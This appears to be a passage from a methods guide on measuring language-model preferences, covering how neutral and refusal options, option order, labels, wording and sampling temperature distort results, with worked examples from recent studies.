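In *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) gave ten models questions that offered no good basis for choosing, such as whether a school should hire Mary or James, and then added the option "prefer not to answer". In one set, about who should receive an advantage, Llama 3.1 70B favoured women over men by 77.4 percentage points when it had to choose. With the extra option it declined 91.9 per cent of the time, but its other answers still showed a gap of 32.6 points between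 the sexes. A high rate of neutral answers is therefore poor evidence that a model is even-handed.

Marcuzzi and colleagues say that adding the option to decline rarely changed the gap by more than 5 points, which is true for questions on which models seldom declined. But on BBQ, a set of ambiguous questions about stereotypes, the models declined at least 80 per cent of the time, and the gap shrank by more than 5 points for nine of the ten models. When most answers are neutral, the rest can't show how the models would have answered if forced to choose.

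Questions with correct answers can show whether a model chooses a neutral option out of habit or because it lacks the information to decide. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, gave models some of a person's preferences and asked whether the person preferred one item to another. If the person prefers a to b and b to c, a preference for a over c follows, but without such a chain the answer can't be determined. Offering the option "there is not enough information to decide" made Gemini 2.5 Pro better at recognising unanswerable questions, but it also led Claude 4.5 Sonnet to choose that option when the answer did follow from the list. Researchers can include a few such questions in a preference study to estimate how prone each model is to overuse the neutral option.

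### The *Mind the Gap* experiment

Mahajan and colleagues tested how much neutral options matter when researchers compare the values models state with the choices they make. They ranked 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy and justice, in two ways for each of 24 models. For the stated ranking, they asked which of two values should take priority, using every pair in both orders and five wordings. For the revealed ranking, they used 3,000 written dilemmas, each with two possible actions linked to different values. Each choice counted as a win for the chosen action's values and a loss for the other action's values, and the Elo rating system used in chess turned these results into a ranking.

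The researchers ran both parts with forced and with expanded choice, and left "equal" and "depends" answers out of the rankings. The temperature was zero throughout. To compare the two rankings, they used Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6 × sum(d²) / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a value's two ranks and n is the number of values, here 16. Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1 and unrelated ones give about 0.

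| Stated preferences | Dilemmas | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Forced | Forced | Varied widely between models; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Expanded | Forced | Markedly higher; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Expanded | Expanded | Near zero or negative for many models |

By the formula, the change from 0.2 to 0.7 means the typical (root-mean-square) difference between a value's two ranks fell from about 5.8 places to 3.6, even though the model and the dilemmas stayed the same.

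The models often chose the neutral options. For stated preferences, the share of neutral answers ranged from 48.2 to 100 per cent. In the dilemmas, the Llama models mostly still chose an action, while some small Mistral models chose the neutral option nearly every time. The correlations exclude models that gave neutral answers in more than 99 per cent of cases.

Dropping the neutral answers can explain both the rise and the fall. Suppose a model compares privacy with each of the 15 other values. It has a clear preference in five cases, four of them for privacy, and no preference in the other ten, where its forced answers split evenly. Privacy then wins 9 of the 15 forced comparisons (60 per cent), but 4 of 5 (80 per cent) if the model can answer "neither" and those answers are dropped. Forced answers in the cases without a preference pull every value towards 50 per cent, where small effects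 of wording can reorder the ranking. Dropping those cases makes the ranking depend only on the clear preferences.

People's judgements follow a similar pattern. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) analysed votes on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. Ties were most common when the chatbots were closely matched, and discarding them made the differences between chatbots look larger.

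The same rule can remove most of the evidence from the dilemmas. If a model is neutral 98 per cent of the time, only 60 of 3,000 dilemmas remain for ranking 16 values, and those 60 may be unusually one-sided. Chance then has a large effect on the ranking. Correlations between unrelated rankings of 16 values have a standard deviation of about 0.26 around zero, so a slightly negative correlation does not mean that a model acts against its stated values.

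It is also easy to read too much into the correlation of 0.7, because the stated ranking behind it uses only comparisons that the model was willing to decide. The extra options may have changed some answers as well as filtering out weak ones. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026), going from two possible actions to four changed which values people and models expressed through their choices, although the added options were new courses of action, not neutral answers. Mahajan and colleagues could separate the two explanations by recalculating the forced ranking from only the pairs that the model decided in the expanded version. If the correlation rose just as much, filtering alone would account for the increase.

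The format also affected whether agreement between stated and revealed rankings appeared to rise with model capability. Across 16 models with published capability scores, the rank correlation between capability and agreement was 0.58 in the mixed design. It was −0.2 with forced choice on both sides and −0.04 with expanded choice on both sides, neither distinguishable from zero.

### When a model won't choose between two tasks

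In a smaller experiment, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 were asked to choose between two tasks at a time from a list of 12. Some were harmless, such as designing a deep-sea creature, and others were harmful, such as planning the sabotage of nuclear power plants. The list also included "do nothing" and "do anything you like". In one condition, the models replied in free text and could decline, and another model identified any choice they made. In the other, they had to select an option because structured output restricted their replies to a fixed template.

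The experimenter converted the choices into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of choosing task i over task j is

P(i over j) = exp(r_i) / (exp(r_i) + exp(r_j))

where r_i and r_j are the two ratings. "Do nothing" had a fixed rating of 0, so a task with a negative rating is one that the model would usually turn down in favour of doing nothing.

Every task's rating had the same sign in both formats and both models, but the sizes often differed substantially. In free text, the models frequently refused to choose between two harmful tasks, which left the ratings of those tasks very uncertain. Structured output made the ratings more precise, but a precise ranking of a sabotage plan against a lethal virus reflects a choice that the models often declined to make when they were allowed to refuse. The refusals were also informative, since they were consistent with both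 tasks ranking below doing nothing. Free text also gave the models room to reason before choosing, so the freedom to refuse may not explain the whole difference between the formats.

### Summarising undecided answers

Suppose a researcher asks a model 100 times to choose between writing metaphors (A) and sorting words (B), with "it depends" as a third option. The model answers "it depends" 60 times, A 30 times and B 10 times.

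| Summary | Figure | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| A among decided answers | 30 of 40, or 75% | When the model picks a task, it usually picks metaphors |
| A among all answers | 30 of 100, or 30% | Someone who asks this question will get "metaphors" about three times in ten |
| Undecided answers | 60 of 100, or 60% | The model usually does not commit itself when the question is put this way |

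All three figures are correct, but a headline that the model "prefers metaphors 75 per cent of the time" would mislead most readers. The 75 per cent figure is also based on only 40 answers, so its margin of error is about 13 points either way.

The choice of summary can reverse a comparison between models. If a second model answers A 60 times and B 40 times and never answers "it depends", the first model chooses metaphors more often as a share of decided answers (75 per cent against 60), but the second chooses them more often as a share of all answers (60 per cent against 30).

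Some researchers count a neutral answer as half a vote for each side, which would give A 60 per cent here. That is reasonable when the model answers "equal", but "it depends" may mean that the model would choose A in nearly every realistic case or in hardly any. In a forced choice, A's share could be anywhere from 30 per cent, if all 60 undecided answers went to B, to 90 per cent, if they all went to A. Narrowing that range requires asking the forced question.

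### Counting refusals separately

A refusal differs from "it depends" because the model declines to answer. Researchers often delete refusals and analyse the rest. This is safe only if the refusals are missing at random, meaning here that the refused questions would have produced the same answers on average as the others. That is rarely a safe assumption, because models tend to refuse particular questions.

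*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) marked 4.3 per cent of its main trials as refusals, and most of these came from two of the 20 dilemmas, both about veterinary cases. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) compared models' answers about values with those of Europeans in a large social survey. The two questions that people most often declined asked for their position on the left–right scale and how often women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment. At least one model refused each question completely, so the main analysis left out both, and so lost its most direct question about politics.

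Researchers may also want to measure refusals themselves. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) asked three small models questions such as how they would feel about renting a room to someone with a mental health condition, and varied whether the person was American or North Korean. Llama 3.1 8B refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. The other two models never refused. A standard analysis would delete the refusals before measuring bias, which would hide this unequal treatment.

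Keeping the refusals and scoring their text did not help. On a measure that counts biased words, the answers about North Koreans scored 2.16 times as high as those about Americans. Including the refusals lowered the ratio to 1.95, because a polite refusal contains no biased words. Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting each group's refusal rate alongside the bias in the remaining answers, which seems right. Counting refusals also takes care. In a second set of prompts, their software initially missed 20 refusals about North Koreans because they contained "can't" with a curly apostrophe. Correcting this raised the ratio of the two groups' refusal rates from 1.15 to 1.76.

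Replies that resemble refusals may need their own category. Most of the invalid Political Compass answers that Röttger and colleagues read discussed the proposition but declined to give an opinion. Similarly, *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* marked 121 replies from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as refusals, but 118 of these were the model's own text, which engaged with the moral question but declined to answer it with a number.

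### Asking both ways

The safest design gives the model every item twice, once with a forced choice and once with neutral options. The version with neutral options should list "equal", "it depends", "not enough information" and "I decline to answer" separately, since they mean different things. The position of these options also matters. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026), moving the "unknown" option changed the overall abstention rate by less than 3 points, but 7.8 per cent of items switched between an answer and an abstention.

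The most useful items to compare are those where the model was neutral in the expanded version. If its forced answers to those items follow the order of the options or split about evenly, they show little sign of a hidden leaning. If they favour the same side across orders and wordings, the model has a consistent tendency that its neutral answers did not show. The researcher can then change irrelevant details, as Ren and colleagues did with colours, to see whether the tendency persists.

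A researcher who can't ask every question twice can check a sample. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), which tests how models respond to international crises, reran one prompt from a random tenth of its scenarios with the option "none of the above" and space for the model's own recommendation. The models proposed 40 alternatives, and human coders matched most of them to options already on the list. This is reasonable evidence that the fixed list left out little.

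Whichever design the researcher uses, the report should give the number of answers in every category, including refusals, for each model and each group of items. Readers can then calculate all three summaries and see which items the decided answers came from.

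## Controlling for option order, labels and wording

A model can answer consistently for reasons unrelated to what the options mean. It may favour the first option in a list, the letter B, or the word "no". Researchers test for this by changing the order, labels or wording, one at a time, while keeping the content the same. If a model prefers metaphors to sorting, it should still choose metaphors when the two options swap places. Asking each question with the options in every order is called counterbalancing.

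### A preference that depends on the order

Suppose a model chooses between metaphors and sorting, and picks metaphors 95 per cent of the time when they are listed first but 45 per cent of the time when they are listed second. A researcher who tested only the first order would report a strong preference for metaphors, while one who tested only the second would report a slight preference for sorting.

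Repeating the question more times in the same order can't reveal the problem, because the first option has the same advantage every time. With 10,000 answers, the margin of error would shrink to about 0.4 percentage points, but the estimate would still be a misleading 95 per cent.

The simplest remedy is to ask equally often in both orders and take the average, which is 70 per cent. The model would choose metaphors this often if a program shuffled the options each time. This method requires no theory of how position affects the answer.

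A researcher may instead want to know what the model would choose if position had no effect, and that does require a theory. A common assumption is that coming first multiplies an option's odds by some factor and coming second divides them by the same factor. Averaging should then use the logarithm of the odds:

L = ln(p / (1 − p))

The two rates have log-odds of 2.94 and −0.20, which average 1.37. Converting back gives 1 / (1 + e^−1.37), or about 80 per cent. The model favours metaphors by odds of about 3.9 to 1, and position multiplies or divides these odds by about 4.8. The plain average of the two rates is lower because the same shift in log-odds moves a rate of 80 per cent further down than up.

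If the model instead takes the first option regardless of content half of the time, and chooses by content the other half, metaphors would have to win 90 per cent of the content-based choices. This gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95 when the metaphor comes first and 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 when it comes second. The same data therefore support 70, 80 or 90 per cent, depending on the question and the assumed mechanism, so a report should always include the rate for each order. The log-odds method also fails when an observed rate is exactly 0 or 100 per cent, because the log-odds are then infinite.

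### Order effects in real models

Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, studied choices with no right answer. They had five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini, choose between two numbers, two first names or two invented city names. Each category had 200 pairs, which the models saw in both orders and with 50 wordings of the question, for a total of 20,000 comparisons.

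In this design, a model choosing only by content would pick the first-listed option exactly half of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the first-listed name 82 per cent of the time. If a model with that rate always gave the same answer to the same prompt, its choice would change with the order in at least 64 per cent of pairs. The other four models picked the first-listed name 51 to 57 per cent of the time. The effect also varied with the subject. GPT-5 mini chose the first-listed name 51 per cent of the time but the first-listed city only 39 per cent. A correction based on one set of questions may therefore be wrong for another.

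With the orders balanced, all five models still preferred larger numbers, which won 70 to 79 per cent of comparisons. The paper's title refers to two invented words that people tend to match with round and spiky shapes. Names with more of the soft "bouba" sounds won 53 to 62 per cent of the time. To separate these influences, Blumer and colleagues fitted a model in which each feature of an option, including coming first, multiplies its odds of winning. Its predictions correlated at 0.94 with results on new, closely matched pairs of numbers and at 0.88 on names. This gives some support to averaging log-odds, but the results they highlight from that check concern features such as whether a number is a multiple of ten, not an option's position.

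Some early models' apparent opinions came mostly from the order and labels of the options. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave models questions from the American Community Survey, a large US government survey, and tested whether they tended to choose the option labelled A. When they averaged each model's answers over all possible orders, base models, which have had no further training to follow instructions, chose almost evenly among the options.

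The option labelled A usually comes first, so a preference for the letter looks the same as a preference for the position. To separate the two, a study has to change the letters and the order independently. Haonan Huang did so in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, which covers ten recent models. With order and meaning balanced, Claude Opus 5 without reasoning chose B about 66 per cent of the time. When the labels were 1 and 2, it chose the two about equally often.

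The number of orders needed for full counterbalancing grows quickly as options are added. Two options have 2 possible orders, four have 24 and five have 120. A researcher can instead draw a random order for each repeat, or rotate the list so that every option appears once in each position. Rotation needs only four orders for four options, but most options keep the same neighbours, so it won't remove effects that depend on which option comes just before another.

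Corrections designed for surveys of people, who tend to favour options near the top of a written list, may not work for LLMs, whose biases can differ. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested nine models, mostly from the Llama 2 family, on 2,578 pairs of original and altered questions, collecting 50 answers to each version at a temperature of 1. No model matched the human pattern on all five biases tested, which included response order and a tendency to agree. All nine also changed their answers significantly in response to misspellings of a kind that doesn't change people's answers.

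Misspellings are a useful control when testing the effect of option order. If swapping two options moves the answers by 5 points, and a few typing errors move them just as far, the researcher has little evidence that the order itself caused the change.

### Reversed scales and different ways of replying

Researchers can reverse the order of a rating scale, but shuffling its steps would make it confusing. Khan and colleagues took 180 questions with four-point scales from international opinion surveys. In one version of a question about the importance of religion, 1 meant "very important" and 4 meant "not at all important", and in the other the scale was reversed. They also compared replies that gave only the option's number with replies that gave its full text. They ran five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at temperature zero.

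Both changes significantly affected every model's answers. To judge the size of the shifts, the researchers converted all answers to a scale from 0 to 1 and compared the shifts with differences between people in 15 countries, which had a standard deviation of 0.114. The shifts often exceeded that figure, which corresponds to about a third of a step per question on a four-point scale, where one step is 0.333.

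The actual shifts may be larger than this comparison suggests, because Khan and colleagues' formula weights each version's average by its share of the answers. With equal numbers of answers in both versions, the formula gives half the difference between the two averages. Whether or not the shifts are larger, reversing the order of the scale could change which country's opinions a model appears to resemble.

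The experiment doesn't show what caused the shifts, because reversing the scale moves "very important" from the top of the list to the bottom and also changes its number from 1 to 4. Reversing the order of the list but keeping each option's number would separate the effects of position and number.

### Changes of wording

Wording is harder to balance than order, because nobody can list all the ways to ask a question. Researchers can only sample them, as Röttger and colleagues did with ten openings for the Political Compass Test. Blumer and colleagues had a language model paraphrase the question "Which of these two names do you prefer?" until they had 50 versions. Differences between the versions accounted for roughly 1 to 20 per cent of the variance in the results, depending on the model and the subject.

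A few versions of the question changed the task. When asked which option it would "put first", Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly chose the name that came first alphabetically. Other versions, including "Please identify your preferred option among these two names," stood out for no obvious reason.

The researchers also looked for the ranking of all the items that contradicted the fewest of the model's choices. With the "put first" wording, only 0.2 per cent of choices between numbers contradicted the ranking, compared with a third when the model was asked which number it would "personally fancy". The "put first" wording was the most consistent, but the model had apparently treated it as an instruction to sort, so consistency is poor evidence that a question measures a preference.

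A researcher with a limited budget will often learn more from a new version of the question than from another repeat. Huang had models rate the same actions with different scales and wordings. In the median case, 90 per cent of the variation between versions came from the changes in scale and wording, and 10 per cent came from chance differences between repeats.

### When "yes" and "no" affect the verdict

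Cheung, Maier and Lieder found in 2025 that models leaned towards "no" in moral dilemmas. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, they did so even where "yes" was the better answer to a logically equivalent question. A "no" to a yes-or-no question could come from the model's moral judgement, a tendency to use that word, or the word's position in the list of answers.

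Huang separated these effects by asking models whether they approved of a course of action and whether they opposed it, with each question asked both with "yes" first and with "no" first. A model that treats the two questions as opposites should answer "yes" half the time overall, whatever its moral views. The study used 20 dilemmas and 1.35 million answers from Claude, GPT and Gemini models, some tested at several reasoning levels.

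Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning answered "yes" about 5 per cent of the time when "yes" was the first option and about 26 per cent when it was the second. It therefore had a strong bias towards "no" and a weaker one towards the last option. The exact figures are uncertain because only 43 per cent of the planned sets of answers for this model were complete and readable. With reasoning switched on, it answered "yes" about 39 per cent of the time when "yes" was the first option.

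Some of what the study counts as bias might be neutrality, because a person who neither approves nor opposes can coherently answer "no" to both questions. But neutrality could not explain why the answers changed with the printed order.

GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning seemed almost free of bias on the yes-or-no questions. When Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, and varied which letter stood for which answer, Luna gave the affirmative answer about 71 per cent of the time. It tended to say that it approved when asked whether it approved, and that it opposed when asked whether it opposed. Yes-or-no questions can hide this tendency because "yes" is always the affirmative answer, so a tendency to affirm and a tendency to avoid the word "yes" could cancel out.

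Even this result depended on the wording. In the main experiment, Huang reversed each question by changing a single verb. Rewriting the whole question instead reduced Luna's rate of affirmative answers to about 57 per cent, which was not distinguishable from chance in the study. The tendency may therefore reflect how Luna handles one type of question rather than its moral judgement in general.

Balancing the yes-or-no questions did produce a stable measure. Averages over the balanced questions had a median correlation of 0.87 with decisions that the models wrote in their own words, and so did the models' ratings of the actions.

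### A model of bias and decisiveness

A question about an easy dilemma may show no bias simply because the model would give the same answer however anyone asked it. Huang describes this with the equation

p± = σ((θ ± m)/s)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. One of the two courses of action in each dilemma causes harm or breaks a moral rule for the greater good. The symbol p+ stands for the probability that the model endorses this course when the word or position favours it, and p− for the probability when the word or position favours the alternative.

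- θ is the model's stance. Huang had the model rate how acceptable each course was, under 24 combinations of scale and wording. The average rating of one course minus that of the other gives a number from −1 to 1.
- m is the model's susceptibility to framing, which is how far the word or position shifts the answer, in the same units as θ.
- s describes decisiveness. When s is small, the answers switch abruptly from one course to the other as θ passes the tipping point. When s is large, they change gradually.

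Taking log-odds of both sides gives (θ + m)/s and (θ − m)/s. Their average is θ/s, so averaging log-odds removes the bias exactly if the equation is right. Half their difference is m/s. In the metaphor example, these two ratios are 1.37 and 1.57. The choices determine only the ratios, so Huang needed ratings to measure θ separately.

Suppose m = 0.2 and s = 0.1. In a dilemma where θ = 0, the model endorses the course 88 per cent of the time with one framing and 12 per cent with the other. If θ = 0.8, it endorses the course more than 99 per cent of the time with both. The susceptibility is the same, but a test made up of easy dilemmas would not reveal it. Gemini 3 Flash had a small average bias in the study, but only three of the 18 dilemmas in the main analysis were close calls for it. GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning also had a small bias, but it had 17 close calls, so its result is better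 evidence of robustness, although the estimate of m still allowed for values from −0.12 to 0.09.

*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), which reviews research on language models as judges, also suggests that swapping the order of two texts affects a judge's verdict far more when the texts are similar in quality. Tjuatja and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, since their models were less likely to change their answers when they were more uncertain. Part of this disagreement may come from how they measured uncertainty, which was by how widely a model's answers to the original question varied. A model with no preference but a strong position effect would give nearly the same answer each time in that one order, so it would look certain.

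Both s and temperature control how sharply answers concentrate on one option, but they apply at different steps. Temperature acts only on the final draw, after the step that s describes, in which the stance in the model's ratings is turned into answer probabilities. The estimates of s ranged from 0.03 to 0.95 even though Huang collected all the main data at a temperature of 1.

To test the distinction, Huang used two models with downloadable weights, Qwen3.6 and Nemotron 3 Nano, whose token probabilities are visible. Comparing these probabilities with the sampled answers gave effective temperatures of 0.90 and 1.00, close to the setting of 1. For the same models, s was between 0.27 and 0.30, and it fell by about half when they reasoned first. This shows that s was not just the temperature setting, but it still depends on temperature. For a single-token answer, a temperature of T divides the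 log-odds by T, so a fit to the sampled answers would return s × T. Models should therefore be compared on s at the same temperature.

Huang also tested whether the equation could use values of m and s from the original dilemmas to predict how strongly the word and position would affect Claude Haiku 4.5 in ten new ones. On a scale from −1 to 1, the predicted average effect of the word was −0.44 and the observed effect was −0.49. For position, the figures were −0.37 and −0.32. Predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.39, and reusing the old average would have been more accurate for position. The equation describes average behaviour reasonably well, but these results are weak support for using it to correct a single answer.

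### What to do when an answer reverses

Suppose a researcher compares writing tasks with sorting tasks in ten pairs, repeating each pair many times in both orders. In three pairs the model chooses writing 90 per cent of the time in either order, and in one pair it does so 10 per cent of the time. In the other six, as in the metaphor example, it chooses writing 95 per cent of the time when writing comes first and 45 per cent when it comes second. Writing would therefore win nine of the ten pairs if it always came first, but only three if it always came second.

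| Treatment of the six reversed pairs | Calculation | Result for writing |
|---|---|---|
| Average all the answers | (3 × 90 + 1 × 10 + 6 × 70) / 10 | 70% of answers |
| Average each pair, then name a winner | 9 of 10 | 90% of pairs |
| Count each reversed pair as a tie, worth half a win | (3 + 6 × 0.5) / 10 | 60% of pairs |
| Drop the reversed pairs | 3 of 4 | 75% of pairs |

Averaging the answers keeps the most information and suits claims about how often the model will choose an option. Naming a winner afterwards counts six modest preferences as outright wins, which is hard to justify if the aim is to measure preference strength.

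Counting a tie is more cautious, and it suits a ranking based on preferences that hold in both orders. But it treats a pair with rates of 95 and 45 per cent in the two orders the same as one with 95 and 5 per cent, although only the second shows no overall preference. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026), which uses a language model to pick the best of several solutions, keeps a verdict only if both orders agree and otherwise picks a winner at random. On average this gives the same result as half a win each, but it adds unnecessary noise to a study of preferences.

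Dropping reversed pairs has the same drawback as dropping neutral answers, because it leaves the pairs with the clearest preferences. If two models reverse on different pairs, the researcher also compares them on different questions. How the researcher handles reversed pairs matters less when they are rare. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* compared three ways of counting ties in people's votes on chatbots, where the median tie rate was 11.4 per cent. Margins between closely matched chatbots stayed small with all three.

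One answer per order is often too little to show whether the order changed the model's choice. A model that chooses metaphors 70 per cent of the time regardless of position will give different answers in the two orders 42 per cent of the time, since 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. These chance reversals split evenly between picking the first-listed option both times and picking the second-listed option both times, so a clear imbalance across many items is evidence of a position effect.

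Setting the temperature to zero removes most of the chance reversals but can hide which option the model prefers. If the reply is a single token, a model that chooses option A 95 per cent of the time when A is listed first and 45 per cent when it is listed second will choose the first-listed option in both orders at temperature zero. A model with rates of 55 and 5 per cent will do the same, although it leans just as strongly towards option B. Telling the two cases apart requires either the token probabilities or repeated samples in each order.

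## Setting the temperature

The studies described so far used different temperatures. Röttger and colleagues used 0, Merzlyakova and colleagues 0.7, and Tjuatja and colleagues 1. Their figures aren't directly comparable, because temperature affects what the answers measure as well as how much they vary.

| Setting | What the answers show | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | The answer the model reaches by taking the most probable token at every step | A product that will itself run at zero, or a test that has to give nearly the same result each time |
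| The provider's default | How often people who use the model in the normal way will get each answer | Claims about what users see |
| A sweep over several values | How far the result depends on the setting | Checking a conclusion before publishing it |

At a temperature of 1, the decoder draws tokens with exactly the probabilities that the model computes. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) uses this setting for that reason, and warns that other values can bias the average answer as well as change the spread of answers.

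Testing several temperatures adds little when the reply is a single token, because the softmax formula can convert the probabilities at one temperature into those at any other. It is more useful when the model reasons first or answers in free text, because nobody can calculate the effect in advance.

### Why temperature zero can give several answers

At temperature zero the decoder makes no random draws, so identical requests ought to produce identical text. On most commercial services they don't. Thinking Machines traced the variation to the way servers handle many users at once:

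1. A server collects requests that arrive at about the same time and processes them together as a batch. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is.
2. To compute token scores, the processor has to add up long lists of numbers. With a large batch, each of its cores can handle whole sums. With a small batch some cores would sit idle, so the software may split a sum between several cores and combine the parts afterwards. The batch size therefore affects the order of the additions.
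3. Computers store these numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order affects the total. On a calculator that keeps three significant digits, 1000 + 4 gives 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1000 + 8 gives 1010.
4. The token scores therefore differ slightly from one batch size to another. This usually changes nothing, but if two tokens are almost tied for first place, *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains, a difference in the last digit can reverse them.
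5. The decoder picks the other token, and the model continues from a different text. Everything after that point can change.

The same request can give unpredictably different results because the server's calculation also depends on what other people send, which the user can't control. The calculation is repeatable if the server receives exactly the same set of requests. People often attribute the variation to processor cores finishing in an unpredictable order, but when Thinking Machines repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor, it got exactly the same result every time.

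Fixing the random seed, the starting value for the decoder's random draws, doesn't help either. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a seed controls the sampling and has no effect on these numerical differences. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) notes that the differences also exist at higher temperatures, where they slightly change the probabilities from which the decoder samples.

Thinking Machines tested how much a model's text varies at temperature zero by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

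Those counts depend on how often the server's batching tipped a near-tie one way or the other, so they don't estimate the model's probability for each phrase. On a less busy server, the same model might have written "Queens" every time. When a researcher repeats a question at temperature zero and reports that the model chose A in 97 per cent of answers, that figure depends on the server as well as the model.

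Thinking Machines then rewrote the relevant parts of the software so that the order of the additions no longer depended on the batch size, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. The fix slows the server down. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved one. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes a later system, LLM-42, that enforces repeatability only for the requests that need it, so most traffic isn't slowed down.

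Researchers who run a model on their own hardware can use software that makes its answers more repeatable. This helps them find bugs or replicate a result exactly, but it doesn't make the answers more representative. Users of commercial services generally don't have this option. Anthropic warns in its documentation, which Didenko and colleagues quote, that identical inputs may produce different outputs even at temperature zero.

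### Different text, same choice

Queens is part of New York City, so a researcher recording Feynman's birthplace would have counted all 1,000 texts as the same answer. The relevant statistic for a measurement is the flip rate, the share of items whose classified answer changes between repeats.

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured changes in both the wording of replies and their compliance. Larsen gave four small models 876 harmful requests from two standard safety tests, with five seeds at each of four temperatures. Claude 3.5 Haiku then labelled each of the 70,080 replies as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. At temperature zero, Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical replies to only 17.6 per cent of the requests, but the labels of its replies differed for just 9.2 per cent. Llama 3.1 8B gave identical replies to 73.4 per cent, and the labels differed for 5.1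 per cent.

Some of these flips came from the judge, Claude. It gave mixed labels to 9 of the 154 requests for which all five of Qwen's replies were identical. If it was equally inconsistent on the other requests, that alone could produce about 51 of Qwen's 81 flips. For Llama, Claude gave mixed labels in only 1 of 643 such cases, so its inconsistency on one model's replies is a poor guide to its inconsistency on another's.

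Larsen ran Claude at its default temperature of 1, which probably contributed. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) had a model score the same 30 replies five times at each of three temperatures. The typical standard deviation of the five scores rose from 0.07 at T = 0 to 0.59 at T = 0.5 and 1.01 at T = 1. The five-score averages ranked the replies about equally well at all three temperatures, but a single score at T = 1 would be less reliable. Anyone who uses a model to label answers should therefore choose and report the judge's temperature separately. Labelling the same few texts twice shows how much of the flip rate comes from the judge.

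### Refusals at four temperatures

Larsen's flip rates rose with temperature in all four models, although most of the increase came at the lower settings.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% | 7.8% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% | 13.9% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% | 16.8% |
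| 1 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% | 19.4% |

A request counts as a flip if even one of its five labels differs from the rest, so these figures can overstate how erratic the models were. Larsen also calculated a stability index, the share of replies to a request that carry its most common label. The average index fell only from 0.977 at T = 0 to 0.942 at T = 1, the highest temperature.

The instability occurred mostly in borderline requests. Across all 20 of Llama's replies to each request, the average index was 0.99 for requests about self-harm and 0.57 for requests that mentioned copyrighted material, where it is less clear whether the model should refuse. A test with only clear cases would therefore show little effect from temperature.

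The scoring rule also affected the flip rate. With all temperatures pooled, an average of 24.9 per cent of requests flipped when Larsen kept the three labels separate. The figure fell to 17.8 per cent when Larsen counted partial compliance as compliance, and to 11.4 per cent when Larsen counted it as refusal. Two studies with different categories can therefore report different flip rates for the same replies.

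In a separate analysis of Llama, a single reply matched the majority of the five replies at the same temperature 98.7 per cent of the time at T = 0 and 90.3 per cent at T = 1. The T = 0 figure compares greedy answers with other greedy answers, so it shows that they are repeatable, but not whether they represent what the model does at the setting people use.

### Miller's case against turning it down

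Researchers often lower the temperature to reduce noise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against this unless the lower temperature is what they want to study. The argument concerns tests with right answers, but it applies equally to the share of items on which a model chooses one option.

Suppose a test consists of true-or-false questions that the model answers with one token. Let x be the probability that it answers a given question correctly at T = 1. The test score varies because questions differ in difficulty, so another set would give a different score, and because the model's answers are partly random. For one question, the variance due to this randomness is x(1 − x). Repeating each question and averaging the results reduces this variance, but only adding more questions can reduce the variance due to differences between questions.

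In Miller's first case, x is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variance between questions is then 1/12, and the chance variance averages 1/6. At temperature zero the model always gives its more probable answer, so x becomes 1 if it was above one half and 0 if it was below. The chance variance falls to 0, but the variance between questions triples to 1/4.

In the second case, x is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, so the model is right 2/3 of the time at temperature 1. Three-quarters of that range is above 1/2, so the model is right 3/4 of the time at temperature 0.

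| | First case, T = 1 | First case, T = 0 | Second case, T = 1 | Second case, T = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| Variance between questions | 1/12 | 1/4 | 1/27 | 3/16 |
| Average chance variance | 1/6 | 0 | 5/27 | 0 |
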